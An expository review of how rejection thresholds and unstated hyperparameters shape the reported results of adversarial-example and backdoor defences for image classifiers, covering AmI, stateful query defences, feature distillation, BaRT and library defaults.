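Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier calls it a dog. In real dog pictures, noise might raise the cat-versus-dog log-odds by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If noise raises them by 2.2 in the altered picture, the standardised value is (2.2 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 4. With a threshold of 3 for this pair, the test would flag the image and suggest "cat" as the correct label.

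CIFAR-10 has ten classes and so 90 ordered pairs of classes, each with its own threshold. Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds on held-out clean and adversarial images, aiming for the highest detection rate with a false positive rate below 1%. Many different sets of 90 thresholds could meet that limit, and the paper does not describe how to search for the best one. Someone who allowed a 1% false positive rate for each pair separately could get an overall rate as high as 9%, because each image faces nine comparisons.

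The paper also leaves the noise partly unspecified. It names three types (uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian) and describes a detector that tests each image against several magnitudes of each type and takes a majority vote, but it does not list the magnitudes. Anyone rebuilding the detector would have to look for them in the team's released code.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 93.8% and 99.1% of PGD attacks on three classifiers, with false positive rates between 0.2% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet classifiers, it caught at least 99.6%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The same rule therefore produced different detection and false positive rates across classifiers, and two of the eight exceeded the 1% false positive target.

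Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the noise and averages each step of the attack over 100 noisy copies of the image. For this experiment they relaxed the target false positive rate to 5%. On their strongest CIFAR-10 classifier, detection fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. A detector held to the original 1% target would have caught fewer of these attacks, so the 28-point drop understates the attack's effect. Tramèr and colleagues later found further weaknesses in the detector with an attack designed for it.

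### A rebuild in which the false positive rate is unclear

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, rebuilt this detector as part of a larger comparison of defences. They used the released code as a guide but applied the method to their own classifiers for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They added Gaussian noise of a single magnitude instead of a mixture. They calculated the CIFAR-10 thresholds using PGD examples with a budget of 0.005, about a sixth of the original 8/255.

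They then calculated thresholds for seven false positive rates and measured accuracy on 1,000 clean test images at each.

| Stated false positive rate | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 78.6% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 78.5% |
| 30% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| 40% | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 78.8% |
| 80% | 99.3% | 79.1% |

In the CIFAR-10 column, clean accuracy rises with the stated rate when it should fall. A detector that wrongly rejects 1% of clean images should leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, and one that rejects 80% should leave it at 20% or less. The stated rate therefore cannot be the share of clean images rejected.

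Mahmood and colleagues write that they computed the thresholds from the mean and spread of the adversarial scores, so the percentage may be the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses. A detector allowed to miss only 1% of them has to reject nearly everything, which would explain the 0.3%. This reading does not explain why the setting made no difference on Fashion-MNIST. It also does not explain how accuracy reached 99.3% on CIFAR-10 when the undefended classifier scored 92.78%, unless the 1,000 images were ones the undefended classifier already got right.

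In the appendix that describes the rebuild, the team does not state which of the seven settings it used in its attack experiments. The defence lowered clean accuracy there by about 21 points on CIFAR-10, to roughly 71%, and by about 18 points on Fashion-MNIST, to roughly 75%. The nearest CIFAR-10 entry in the table is the 40% setting, at 75.2%, which is about 4 points higher. On Fashion-MNIST, every setting in the table has higher accuracy than the defence had in the experiments.

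Roth and colleagues reported that the accuracy of their strongest CIFAR-10 classifier on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. The rebuild lost more accuracy, but it used a different classifier, noise, attack budget and thresholds, so its results do not show which of these caused the larger drop.

The loss also affects how well the defence seems to resist attacks. In the strongest CIFAR-10 test by Mahmood and colleagues, a black-box attacker had all the training data and could query the defence. Under one multi-step attack, accuracy was 25.9% for the undefended classifier and 57.8% for the rebuilt defence, a gain of 32 points.

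The fall in clean accuracy from 92.78% to 71.4% means that the detector rejected about 23% of the images that the classifier gets right. If a detector rejected 23% of all images at random, and each rejected adversarial example counted as a success, accuracy under this attack would rise to about 43%, so random rejection could account for about 17 of the 32 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the defence gained only 2.3 points on average against attackers of this type, far less than it lost on clean images.

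### Plotting every threshold

A paper can avoid depending on a single threshold by reporting results for every threshold. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, did this for a detector that examines several layers of a network. For each chosen layer, they trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to predict the image's class from that layer's output. Another support vector machine combines the results into one score per class. The defence rejects the image if no score exceeds a threshold θ.

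The detector here rejects inputs with low scores, so raising θ makes it stricter, whereas raising the threshold in feature squeezing makes that detector more lenient. Anyone reimplementing a defence therefore needs to know whether it rejects scores above or below the threshold, as well as the threshold's value.

Sotgiu and colleagues set θ so that the defence rejected 10% of clean images. They also plotted accuracy under attack against the false positive rate for a range of thresholds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a separate curve for each attack strength. As θ rises, the defence catches more adversarial examples and rejects more clean images. A reader who can tolerate only 2% false positives can read the accuracy at that rate from the curves instead of relying on the 10% setting.

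Their attack makes such curves easy to produce. It lowers the score of the true class and raises that of the strongest competing class. Its objective does not contain θ, so one set of adversarial examples can be evaluated at every threshold. An attack designed to finish just above a particular θ would have to be rerun for each threshold.

The main results compare the multi-layer method with an earlier version that examines only the last layer. Both versions reject 10% of clean images, so a looser threshold cannot explain the multi-layer version's slightly higher accuracy under attack. Neither version can recognise adversarial examples when the attacker is allowed to make large changes to the image.

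When calculating accuracy, Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejection as an error on clean images but as correct under any attack, however weak. Suppose a classifier rejects 10% of clean images and is right about every image it accepts. Its accuracy would be 90% without an attack and would rise to 100% under an attack too weak to change anything. This increase equals the false positive rate, which depends on the choice of θ.

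### A ceiling on detection for defences that remember queries

Stateful defences look for suspicious sequences of queries instead of judging each image separately. Black-box attackers often send many slightly different versions of one image to learn how the classifier responds. A stateful defence stores recent queries and flags a new one as too similar if it is within a threshold distance τ of any of them.

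*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the false positive rate of a stateful defence limits its detection rate. It starts with a simplified model in which the defence rounds every pixel to the nearest whole number and flags a query if its rounded version matches that of an earlier query. The model assumes that natural images lie near whole numbers and that the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β.

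For an image with a single pixel, the result is

detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − false positive rate).

The first bracket is the probability that the noise moves a pixel by more than half a unit, which is enough to take it out of its bin if it started in the middle. With β = 0.5, this probability is 32%, so a defence with a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 69% of attack queries, and one with a rate of 10% at most 71%. With β = 1, the limits fall to 39% and 44%. An attacker who spreads queries more widely is therefore harder to catch at any given false positive rate.

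The printed formula for images with d pixels mistakenly raises the first bracket to the power d, which gives the probability that every pixel leaves its bin. The rounded image changes if even one pixel leaves its bin, so the correct probability is 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d. The printed limit is still valid, but it is much too high. With two pixels, β = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the printed limit on the detection rate is 90% and the corrected limit is 47%.

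Hooda and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the detection rate of defences that measure similarity on a continuous scale. The limit depends on the false positive rate, the average distance between natural images, the size of the attacker's noise and how unevenly the defence's similarity measure stretches distances. If natural images are much farther apart than the attacker's queries, the limit is close to 100%. A real defence's detection rate could be anywhere at or below the limit.

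The team tested two existing defences, Blacklight and PIHA, on ImageNet and on TinyImages, which contains 32×32 photographs. They varied τ and estimated false positives from up to a million images per setting. Detecting more attack queries always meant accepting more false positives, and this trade-off worsened as β increased. On ImageNet, both defences did poorly once β exceeded 0.01.

Blacklight combines a rejection threshold, τ, with quantisation. It sorts pixel values from 0 to 255 into bins of width 50, slides a window across the image and converts the contents of each window into a hash, a short code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. It keeps 50 hashes per image and counts how many differ between two images. Hooda and colleagues report the bin width, the number of hashes and the window size, which was 20 for TinyImages and 50 for ImageNet. The value of τ would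 mean little without these settings, because they determine the distances it is compared with.

The chance of a false alarm also depends on the size of the query store. The continuous version of the theorem defines a false positive for one pair of natural images, but a working defence compares each new query with its whole store. If the defence flags one pair in a million as too similar, a query compared with 100,000 independent stored images has nearly a 10% chance of a false alarm.

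### Thresholds on compressed models

A threshold may also stop working when someone changes the model after setting the threshold. For example, developers often compress models by storing their weights with fewer bits. This is also called quantisation, although it applies to the model and not to the brightness levels of an image.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested how compression affects defences against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. Their trigger was a white 3×3 square in the corner of an image, which made the classifier choose class 0. They added it to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They then applied five published defences to each of the two resulting models at 32 bits, 8 bits and a simulated 4 bits.

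| Precision | Backdoors detected, out of 10 tests | Attack success, CIFAR-10 / GTSRB | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 / GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 8 bits | 0 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 4 bits | 1 | 91.0% / 99.3% | 52.7% / 95.6% |

All three detections came from one defence, Neural Cleanse. The other four had already missed both backdoors at full precision, so the study could not show whether compression made them worse. The fall from 2 detections to 0 therefore comes from one defence on two models.

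Pandey and Ye suggest several reasons why defences might fail on compressed models. One is that some defences set their thresholds from clean data at full precision, and compression may shift the scores enough to make those thresholds wrong. The 0.3-point shift in the Gaussian example shows how this could happen, but the experiments did not test it.

The defence named in this explanation is STRIP, which blends each input with random clean images and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes. A trigger keeps the prediction unusually certain. STRIP had detected neither backdoor at 32 bits, so moving to 8 bits could not have made its detection worse.

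The study's rule for STRIP is also questionable. It flags a model if more than 5% of held-out images have an uncertainty score below the 5th percentile for clean images. The study assumes that the defender holds only clean data. If the held-out images are clean, about 5% of them will fall below that percentile by definition, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

The Neural Cleanse failure does not look like a threshold problem either. For each class, this defence searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model choose that class, and it flags any class whose trigger is unusually small. On CIFAR-10 at 32 bits, the backdoored class had a trigger size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, every class had a trigger size of 27.9, so no threshold could single out the backdoored one.

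Pandey and Ye attribute the identical sizes to the search, which follows gradients that the 8-bit weights may flatten or break. Compression left the model's accuracy and attack success unchanged to one decimal place, which also suggests that the backdoor stayed intact and the search failed. They recommend running such defences before compression.

The study leaves some of its own thresholds unspecified. For a defence called Spectral Signatures, it requires a ratio to exceed "a threshold" but gives no value. For another defence, Fine-Pruning, it flags a model if more than 0.1% of its neurons are dormant, but does not state how low a neuron's activity must be to count as dormant. The public code may specify both values. The test protocol also trains only backdoored models, so it cannot measure how often any of these rules would flag a clean model.

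Testing the threshold explanation would require a detector that works at full precision. Researchers could measure both of its error rates on the 8-bit model, first with the old threshold and then with one recalculated from clean 8-bit scores. If recalculating restored the original rates, the old threshold would have been the cause.

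## What happens when a decisive parameter is never defined?

AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", detects adversarial examples in face recognition by running each photograph through two versions of the same network and rejecting it if they disagree about whose face it is. AmI has no rejection threshold, but the settings for how strongly the designers altered the second version serve as one, because they affect how often the two versions disagree.

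*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) presented AmI, a method for detecting adversarial examples. The paper reported an average detection rate of 94% across seven attacks, with a false positive rate of 9.91%. It never defined β, a setting in one of its formulas. A team that later reran AmI measured detection rates between 19% and 98%, depending on β and the attack.

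### How AmI alters the network

AmI first looks for "witnesses", neurons that respond to a particular facial feature. For the nose, it pastes other people's noses onto a face and keeps the neurons in each layer whose values change by more than the median. It then pastes the original nose onto other faces and keeps the neurons whose values change by no more than the median. A witness must pass both tests. Tao and colleagues did this for each eye, the nose and the mouth, using ten images. They found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in any layer of VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network.

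AmI builds the second network by changing neuron values as they pass through each layer, with no further training. It weakens any non-witness neuron whose value v is above the witnesses' average:

v′ = e^(−(v − μ) / (α·σ)) · v

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the witness values in the same layer, and α is 100. A neuron two standard deviations above the mean loses about 2% of its value. The paper describes α as the magnitude of weakening, although a larger α weakens less. In some layers, the weakening step also trims the edges of the non-witness neurons' outputs and stretches what remains back to full size.

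AmI strengthens every witness neuron with a second formula:

v′ = ε·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min) / (β·σ))) · v

In this formula ε is a strengthening factor of 1.15, not the perturbation budget, and β is 60. The paper doesn't define "min" either, but it is presumably the smallest witness value in the layer. The first term raises every witness by 15%. The second can add up to another 100%, and β controls how quickly it grows. The formula multiplies a witness two standard deviations above the minimum by 1.18 at β = 60, 1.37 at β = 8 and 1.48 at β = 5. A smaller β therefore strengthens witnesses more, and the effects can build up from layer to layer.

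A reader can work all this out from the formula, and the paper states the value 60, so anyone can implement the step. The more serious omission is how that value was chosen. Tao and colleagues write that they chose ε and β using 100 unaltered images kept apart from the test set, but they do not say what they were trying to optimise or which values they tried. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), no reviewer asked about β, although one noticed a stray index in another formula.

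### A different β for each attack

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reran AmI with the original code and data and could not reproduce its detection rates at β = 60. They then changed β until the rates matched. Ma withdrew the third version of this preprint on 22 October 2023, with no reason listed in its public record. Ma and Ye repeated the main findings in a March 2025 paper.

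The patch attack pastes a computer-generated patch onto the face, and the glasses attack uses a patch shaped like spectacles. Both are designed to make the network misidentify the face as a particular person, either the first in its list ("first") or the one listed after the correct person ("next"). FGSM is the single-step fast gradient sign method, and BIM repeats it in smaller steps.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Rerun at β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
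|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

The table doesn't prove Ma and colleagues' conclusion that Tao and colleagues obtained their high rates by tuning β. Tao and colleagues used 100 images per attack. If AmI detects 36 of them at β = 60 and nearly all at some much smaller value, it will probably detect about 85 at some value in between, whatever setting produced the original 85%. A single value that matched all six rates would have been better evidence. Setting β = 8 matches both patch rates, but these are so close to 100% that many strong settings might give similar results.

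The original paper's description also suggests that β was not tuned for each attack. Unaltered images can show how many false alarms a setting causes, but not how many attacks it catches. The paper gives only one false positive rate for AmI on each of two sets of unaltered photographs (9.91% and 8.97%), whereas five values of β would probably have produced five different rates on each set. The 2023 preprint reports no false positive rate for any of its tuned values, so it matched only half of each published result. No one could deploy a detector that needs a different β for each attack, because the defender doesn't know which attack is coming.

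The range of values a team searches can also determine which of two algorithms looks better, as Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. With AmI, searching only values near 60 would suggest that the detector barely works on patches, while searching only values near 8 would suggest that it is excellent.

### The part of the defence that β does not control

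Tao and colleagues also tested weakening and strengthening separately. Their results raise the possibility that the failed reproduction had little to do with β.

| Attack | Weakening only (original) | Strengthening only (original) | Both (rerun at β = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 94% | 8% | 19% |
| Patch, next | 97% | 19% | 40% |
| Glasses, first | 71% | 16% | 36% |
| Glasses, next | 76% | 19% | 44% |
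| FGSM | 86% | 46% | 66% |
| BIM | 87% | 41% | 61% |

The weakening formula does not contain β. If weakening alone catches 94% of patch attacks, a working copy of AmI should catch most of them at β = 60, unless strengthening cancels the effect. It didn't in the original experiments, where the two steps together caught 97%. Yet the rerun caught only 19%. In every row, the rerun's result is 11 to 25 percentage points above the original result for strengthening alone and at least 20 points below the original result for weakening alone.

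This pattern would fit a rerun in which the weakening step was partly broken or missing, perhaps because the software skipped the trimming and stretching. Lowering β might then have compensated by strengthening the witnesses much more. This is an inference, but running the weakening step alone in the later team's setup would test it directly. Running the three attacks designed by Carlini and Wagner, which the preprint's table leaves out, would also test it. The original paper reports that strengthening alone caught between 76% and 100% of these, so a copy with a broken weakening step should still do well on them at β = 60.

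A NeurIPS reviewer asked why strengthening alone failed on patches and glasses when weakening did not. The published paper does not explain this, which makes it harder for others to tell whether their copy works correctly.

An unnoticed difference of this kind would not be unusual. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) lists unclear notation and unstated "minor" details among the main reasons that attempts to rebuild published methods fail. The list is based on recollection rather than a count, but the paper also notes that the reproducers rarely suspected a result of being false.

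### Carlini's attack

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. The AmI paper did not state what an attacker was allowed to do, and Carlini learned the intended perturbation budget only through personal communication with AmI's designers. The budget was 0.01 per pixel, which Carlini describes as a third of the usual one. Anyone working from the AmI paper alone would have had to guess it.

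The attacker ignores the defence while creating each image. They pick a wrong identity at random and alter the photograph until the original network classifies it as that person with high confidence. They then check the second network. If both networks give the same wrong identity, AmI has no disagreement to detect and the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker picks another identity and tries again. This worked on every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI detected 0% of the final images.

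That 0% is compatible with a high detection rate for single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that (1 − p)²⁵ is about one half, which gives p ≈ 2.7%. AmI would then have rejected about 97% of individual attempts, close to the rates in the original paper. This estimate is rough, since some photographs are surely easier to attack than others, but it suggests that Carlini attacked a detector that worked roughly as described. According to Ma and colleagues, Carlini's code used β = 60.

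An attacker with a private copy of AmI can test images offline and submit only the one that passes, so the 0% is the relevant figure for a white-box attacker. An attacker who had to submit every attempt to a live system would get about two dozen rejections first, which the operator might notice.

### The reply with β = 5

Ma and colleagues object that Carlini counted only the cases AmI misses, those in which both networks make the same mistake. This is a weak criticism of a security test, because attackers deliberately search for such images and need only one. The objection would be fair if someone read the 0% as AmI's detection rate for adversarial examples in general.

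They also reply that AmI catches the missed images when β is 5. They used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 images and tested AmI on them at both settings. The 2025 paper reports that AmI missed three images at β = 60 and flagged all three at β = 5.

According to the same paper's results table, the original network still identified 5,385 of the images correctly at β = 5, and AmI flagged 4,948 of those, or 92%. By the study's own definitions, these are false positives. This rate is not quite comparable with the 9.91% in the original paper, because the attack code had altered these images, but the difference is too large to ignore. A detector that flagged 92% of images at random would catch all three of the missed ones 78% of the time. The reply therefore gives almost no evidence that β = 5 helps AmI tell adversarial images from ordinary ones.

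The original network misidentified 13 images in the run at β = 60 and 1,320 in the run at β = 5. β cannot explain this difference, because it changes only the second network. Something else must have changed, such as the images, the way the software loaded them or the copy of the network, so comparing the two runs cannot isolate the effect of β.

Even 1,320 is only about 20% of the images, while Carlini's attack fooled the original network every time. Most of the regenerated images were therefore not adversarial examples for the network Ma and Ye tested. One possible cause is file handling, because a budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels, and rounding or JPEG compression could remove much of a perturbation that small. The 2023 preprint does not state how the team saved the images.

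A sound comparison would also have repeated the attack at the new setting. Carlini's method selects images that pass a particular version of AmI, so a different version may well catch some of them. An attacker who knows that β is 5 would keep trying until an image passed that version. Readers could then judge whether the new setting had made AmI stronger from the number of attempts needed and the false positive rate on unaltered photographs.

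### Different computers, different results

Ma and colleagues also found that AmI's results varied with the operating system and the deep-learning framework. Their evidence is screenshots, each covering a few images. With the Caffe framework on Windows, AmI flagged none of four images, while another setup flagged two of three. These samples can show that individual outcomes changed, but they are too small to give a useful estimate of how much detection rates differ.

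Changing the framework may also have changed the defence. Tao and colleagues wrote AmI for Caffe and later released a separate version for PyTorch. A difference between the two could come from the arithmetic, the converted VGG-Face network or the new AmI code. The preprint suggests that the network's accuracy may vary between versions, or that the operating system may affect the neurons, but it tests neither idea.

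Software differences can change a network's predictions. In *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019), a network labelled an image "0" in one framework and "8" after conversion to another. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) ran one network on five phone models with the same photographs and found unstable predictions in only 0.64% of cases. The likely cause was how each operating system decoded JPEG files, because the instability disappeared with PNG files, which store exact pixel values.

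According to *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), small numerical differences are harmless while the leading answer is well ahead, but they can change it when two answers are almost tied. AmI may be more exposed than an ordinary classifier because it compares the leading answers of two networks, and a change in either can reverse its decision. To find the source of the differences, someone could feed identical pixel values to both frameworks and compare the networks layer by layer, first without AmI's changes and then with them.

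## How have researchers who rebuilt or compared defences filled the gaps?

### Nine defences on two datasets

Anyone who compares several defences has to choose many settings that the original papers left out, often for datasets those papers never used. Mahmood and colleagues, who rebuilt the Odds are Odd detector, implemented eight other defences for the same study. They tested all nine on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST against black-box attackers. For each attack, they reported the difference in accuracy with and without the defence. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points on each dataset.

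The study's appendix describes where the settings came from, and the table covers six of the defences. Ensemble diversity trains three networks whose wrong guesses differ. Error-correcting codes replace the usual class scores with longer code words, and ComDefend uses neural networks to compress and reconstruct each image.

| Defence | What the team worked from | Where the settings came from | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
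|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 92.8% |
| Ensemble diversity | public code | original paper | 94.3% |
| Error-correcting codes | public code | original code | 89.1% |
| ComDefend | public code and trained networks | original networks | 88% |
| Distribution classifier | partial code, advice from its designers | original paper and advice | about 83% |
| Feature distillation | public code for ImageNet | new search | 71.4% |
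| Barrage of Random Transforms | code snippets, advice from its designers | advice, then a test of two training methods | 70.5% |

The last two defences lost the most clean accuracy. They are also the two in the table whose designers had tested them only on ImageNet, so the team had no published settings for small images.

The strongest defence in the study was Buffer Zones (BUZz), which gained 66.7 points under one attack on CIFAR-10. Three of the four researchers had also designed BUZz, and they took their attack set-up from the BUZz paper. This does not show that they favoured it, but they had to guess settings for other people's defences but not their own, which makes the ranking less certain than the individual measurements.

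### Searching for new settings

*Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) modified JPEG compression to remove adversarial changes while keeping the details that a classifier needs. JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, or frequencies, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The coefficient of each frequency is the amount of that pattern in the block. The compressor divides every coefficient by a quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decompressor multiplies it by the step again. With a step of 30, a coefficient of 44 becomes 1.47, rounds to 1 and returns as 30.

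Rounding only once can make an adversarial change larger. Rounded to the nearest multiple of 30, a coefficient of 44 becomes 30. If an attacker raises it to 54, it becomes 60, so a change of 10 has grown to 30. The stronger version of the defence therefore compresses twice. The first pass happens before the attacker alters the image, for instance in the camera, and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of 30. If the attacker then raises a coefficient from 30 to 40, the second pass rounds it back to 30.

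This works for any change smaller than half a step. An attacker with a budget of ε can change a coefficient by at most 8ε, so the step must be larger than 16ε. On JPEG's 0–255 brightness scale, Liu and colleagues calculate a minimum step of 20.5 for a budget of 0.005 and 61.4 for a budget of 0.015.

Large steps also erase useful detail, so the defence sorts the frequencies into two bands. Liu and colleagues measured how much the coefficient at each frequency varies across clean images, reasoning that classifiers learn most from the frequencies that vary most. The 15 most variable frequencies (the "accuracy sensitive" band) get a step of 20, and the other 49 (the "malicious defense" band) get a step of 30. With these settings, the two-pass version correctly classified an average of 91% of adversarial ImageNet images across six attacks, and clean accuracy fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%.

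The abstract also reports about 60% accuracy under BPDA, the attack that broke thermometer encoding, with a loss of about 1% in clean accuracy. In the paper's results table, the standard steps of 20 and 30 lowered clean accuracy by one point but gave only 10% accuracy under BPDA. Reaching 60% took steps three times as large, which lowered clean accuracy by four points, from 78% to 74%. Someone who used the standard steps and expected 60% would wrongly suspect a mistake in their own code.

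Mahmood and colleagues chose new steps because their images were much smaller than ImageNet's. An 8×8 block covers 1/784 of a 224×224 photograph but 1/16 of a CIFAR-10 image, so losing detail within a block removes far more of the picture. They ran a grid search over ten values between 10 and 100 for each step. For each of the 100 combinations, they measured accuracy on clean test images and on 500 adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

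On CIFAR-10, several combinations gave a reasonable compromise, and the team "arbitrarily" picked 70 and 40, with 71.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.2% on adversarial ones. On Fashion-MNIST, no combination did well on both measures. The team again used 70 and 40, which gave 89.34% on clean images and 9% on adversarial ones, the highest adversarial accuracy of all 100 combinations.

The attack budgets in the search probably explain much of this. They were 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST, while Liu and colleagues had checked their rule on budgets between 0.005 and 0.015. By the same rule, the new budgets would require steps above 205 and 614, but the grid stopped at 100. A wider grid would probably not have helped, because steps that large would erase most of the image. The search therefore suggests that feature distillation cannot protect small images from large perturbations,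 but it gives no information about the much smaller perturbations that Liu and colleagues considered.

### What the rebuild itself leaves unclear

Mahmood and colleagues documented their choices in unusual detail, but their appendix contradicts itself about which quantisation step belongs to which frequency band. The text assigns the larger step, 70, to the malicious-defence band, which contains the frequencies that matter least to the classifier. This matches the original paper. The caption under the plot of the search results assigns it to the accuracy-sensitive band. A team that followed the caption would build a defence that discards more detail from the frequencies that matter most to the classifier.

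If the experiments matched the caption, the swap could partly explain why the rebuild lost 21 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the original lost one point on ImageNet. The appendix also omits how many frequencies each band contains and whether the team ranked the frequencies again for the new datasets. The ranking may well differ between Fashion-MNIST's small grey pictures of clothes and ImageNet's photographs. Readers should be able to check these points in the team's released code.

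The order of compression and attack is also uncertain. The 16ε rule assumes that the first compression happens before the attack. The team seems to have followed this order in the grid search, compressing images once before creating the adversarial examples, but the appendix does not state whether the main experiments did the same. If the attacker altered the image before both passes, the first pass could enlarge the change, as in the example where 10 became 30, and the second would preserve the enlarged version.

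### Asking the designers

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen transformations, such as swirling, zooming and adding noise, to each image in a random order and with random strengths. Its designers had published snippets of code but not a working program. Mahmood and colleagues contacted them and followed their advice as closely as possible.

The team still had to change the defence. The snippets needed a particular version of scikit-image, an image-processing library, and that version conflicted with the team's other software. In the version the team used instead, the code for one denoising transformation was invalid, so they rewrote it with less random settings. When a sequence of transformations produced invalid pixel values, the program drew a new sequence. This happened 47 times in 50,000 images, too rarely to matter. On Fashion-MNIST, the team had to drop two of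 the ten groups of transformations because they only work on colour images.

The training method made a larger difference. BaRT's designers took a network already trained on ordinary images and trained it for 50 more epochs, or passes through the data, on transformed images. When Mahmood and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the network classified 98.87% of its training images correctly but only 62.65% of the test images. They then trained a new network on transformed images from the start for 200 epochs, which raised test accuracy to 70.53%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same change raised test accuracy from 77.80% to 80.41%.

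The team used the second method for both datasets, which departs from the original but gives BaRT a better chance of performing well. The new networks trained on transformed images for at least twice as long, which may explain some of the improvement. Either way, two teams using identical transformations could differ by eight points in clean accuracy because of training settings alone.

The number of transformations per image mattered even more. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for an attacker who uses FGSM and has the training data but cannot query the defence. The undefended classifier's accuracy under this attack was 44.3%.

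| Transformations per image | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | +15.1 points |
| 4 | 75% | +9.8 points |
| 7 | 61% | +3.6 points |
| 10 | 49% | −3.9 points |

A paper that named only "BaRT" could therefore report that the defence helps or that it does harm. Training may explain part of the decline. The designers' method applies at most five transformations to each training image, and the appendix does not state whether Mahmood and colleagues raised this limit for the versions with seven and ten. If they didn't, those networks had to classify images more distorted than any they were trained on.

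The team also contacted the designers of the distribution classifier. This defence randomly resizes and pads an image many times, runs the ordinary classifier on every copy, and passes the spread of outputs to a small second classifier that makes the final decision. The designers had released code only for the second classifier. They sent the team a version of it, along with recommended training settings.

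The original paper suggested ranges for the random resizing, and Mahmood and colleagues used the one for an iterated form of FGSM. For CIFAR-10, this meant shrinking the 32-pixel images to between 19 and 25 pixels. They used the same range against every attack, as a real defender would have to. If the original results used a different range for each attack, a correct rebuild with one range could still do worse than the original.

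The number of random copies is uncertain too. For training, the appendix lists 100 copies per image on Fashion-MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. For testing, it lists 50 and 100 respectively, with a note that this matches the training. Either one pair of numbers is the wrong way round, or the team switched them by accident. The effect on accuracy is probably small, since 50 copies already give a fair estimate of the spread, but using 100 roughly doubles the defence's running time.

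To check the rebuild, the team compared its clean accuracy with the original paper's. On images that the undefended classifier already got right, they measured 87.48% for CIFAR-10 and 97.76% for Fashion-MNIST, which they describe as consistent with the published results. On all test images, accuracy was about 83% and 92%. A team that used all test images for the comparison would find its copy four to six points short and might change settings unnecessarily.

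### Accepting a library's defaults

Researchers can also take a defence from a software library and use the library's defaults for any values the paper omits. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* and Infinitode's *Defenses Functions* document two libraries' versions of several of the same defences. Their defaults differ from the values in the original papers and, for feature squeezing, from each other.

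| Setting | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Infinitode | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, levels | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Feature squeezing, bits per channel | 8 | 4 | 1 on MNIST |
| Smoothing, window width in pixels | 3 | 3 | 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |

Buckman and colleagues never tested thermometer encoding with 10 levels, and their white-box results on CIFAR-10 differed by 12 points between 8 and 16 levels, so users of the 10-level default have no published figure to compare with. Ten levels have nine boundaries, so an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can push 9 × 0.062 = 56% of possible brightness values into another bin, compared with 93% for 16 levels.

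The 8-bit default for feature squeezing is more serious. Eight bits allow 256 brightness levels, the same number as an ordinary image file, so the squeezer leaves such an image unchanged. It also leaves an attack unchanged if the attacker shifts each pixel by a whole number of levels. Anyone who ran the defence without setting the bit depth would find that it gives no protection, and might blame the method. With Infinitode's 4 bits, the same experiment would use 16 levels.

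The toolbox's feature-squeezing class only squeezes the image. It does not compute a score or include a rejection threshold, so it cannot reproduce Xu and colleagues' detection rates by itself.

For JPEG compression, the toolbox sets the image quality to 50. Liu and colleagues used a quality of 90 when they compared standard JPEG with their own method, because they wanted to lose no more than one point of clean accuracy. In their tests, a quality of 50 stopped more attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

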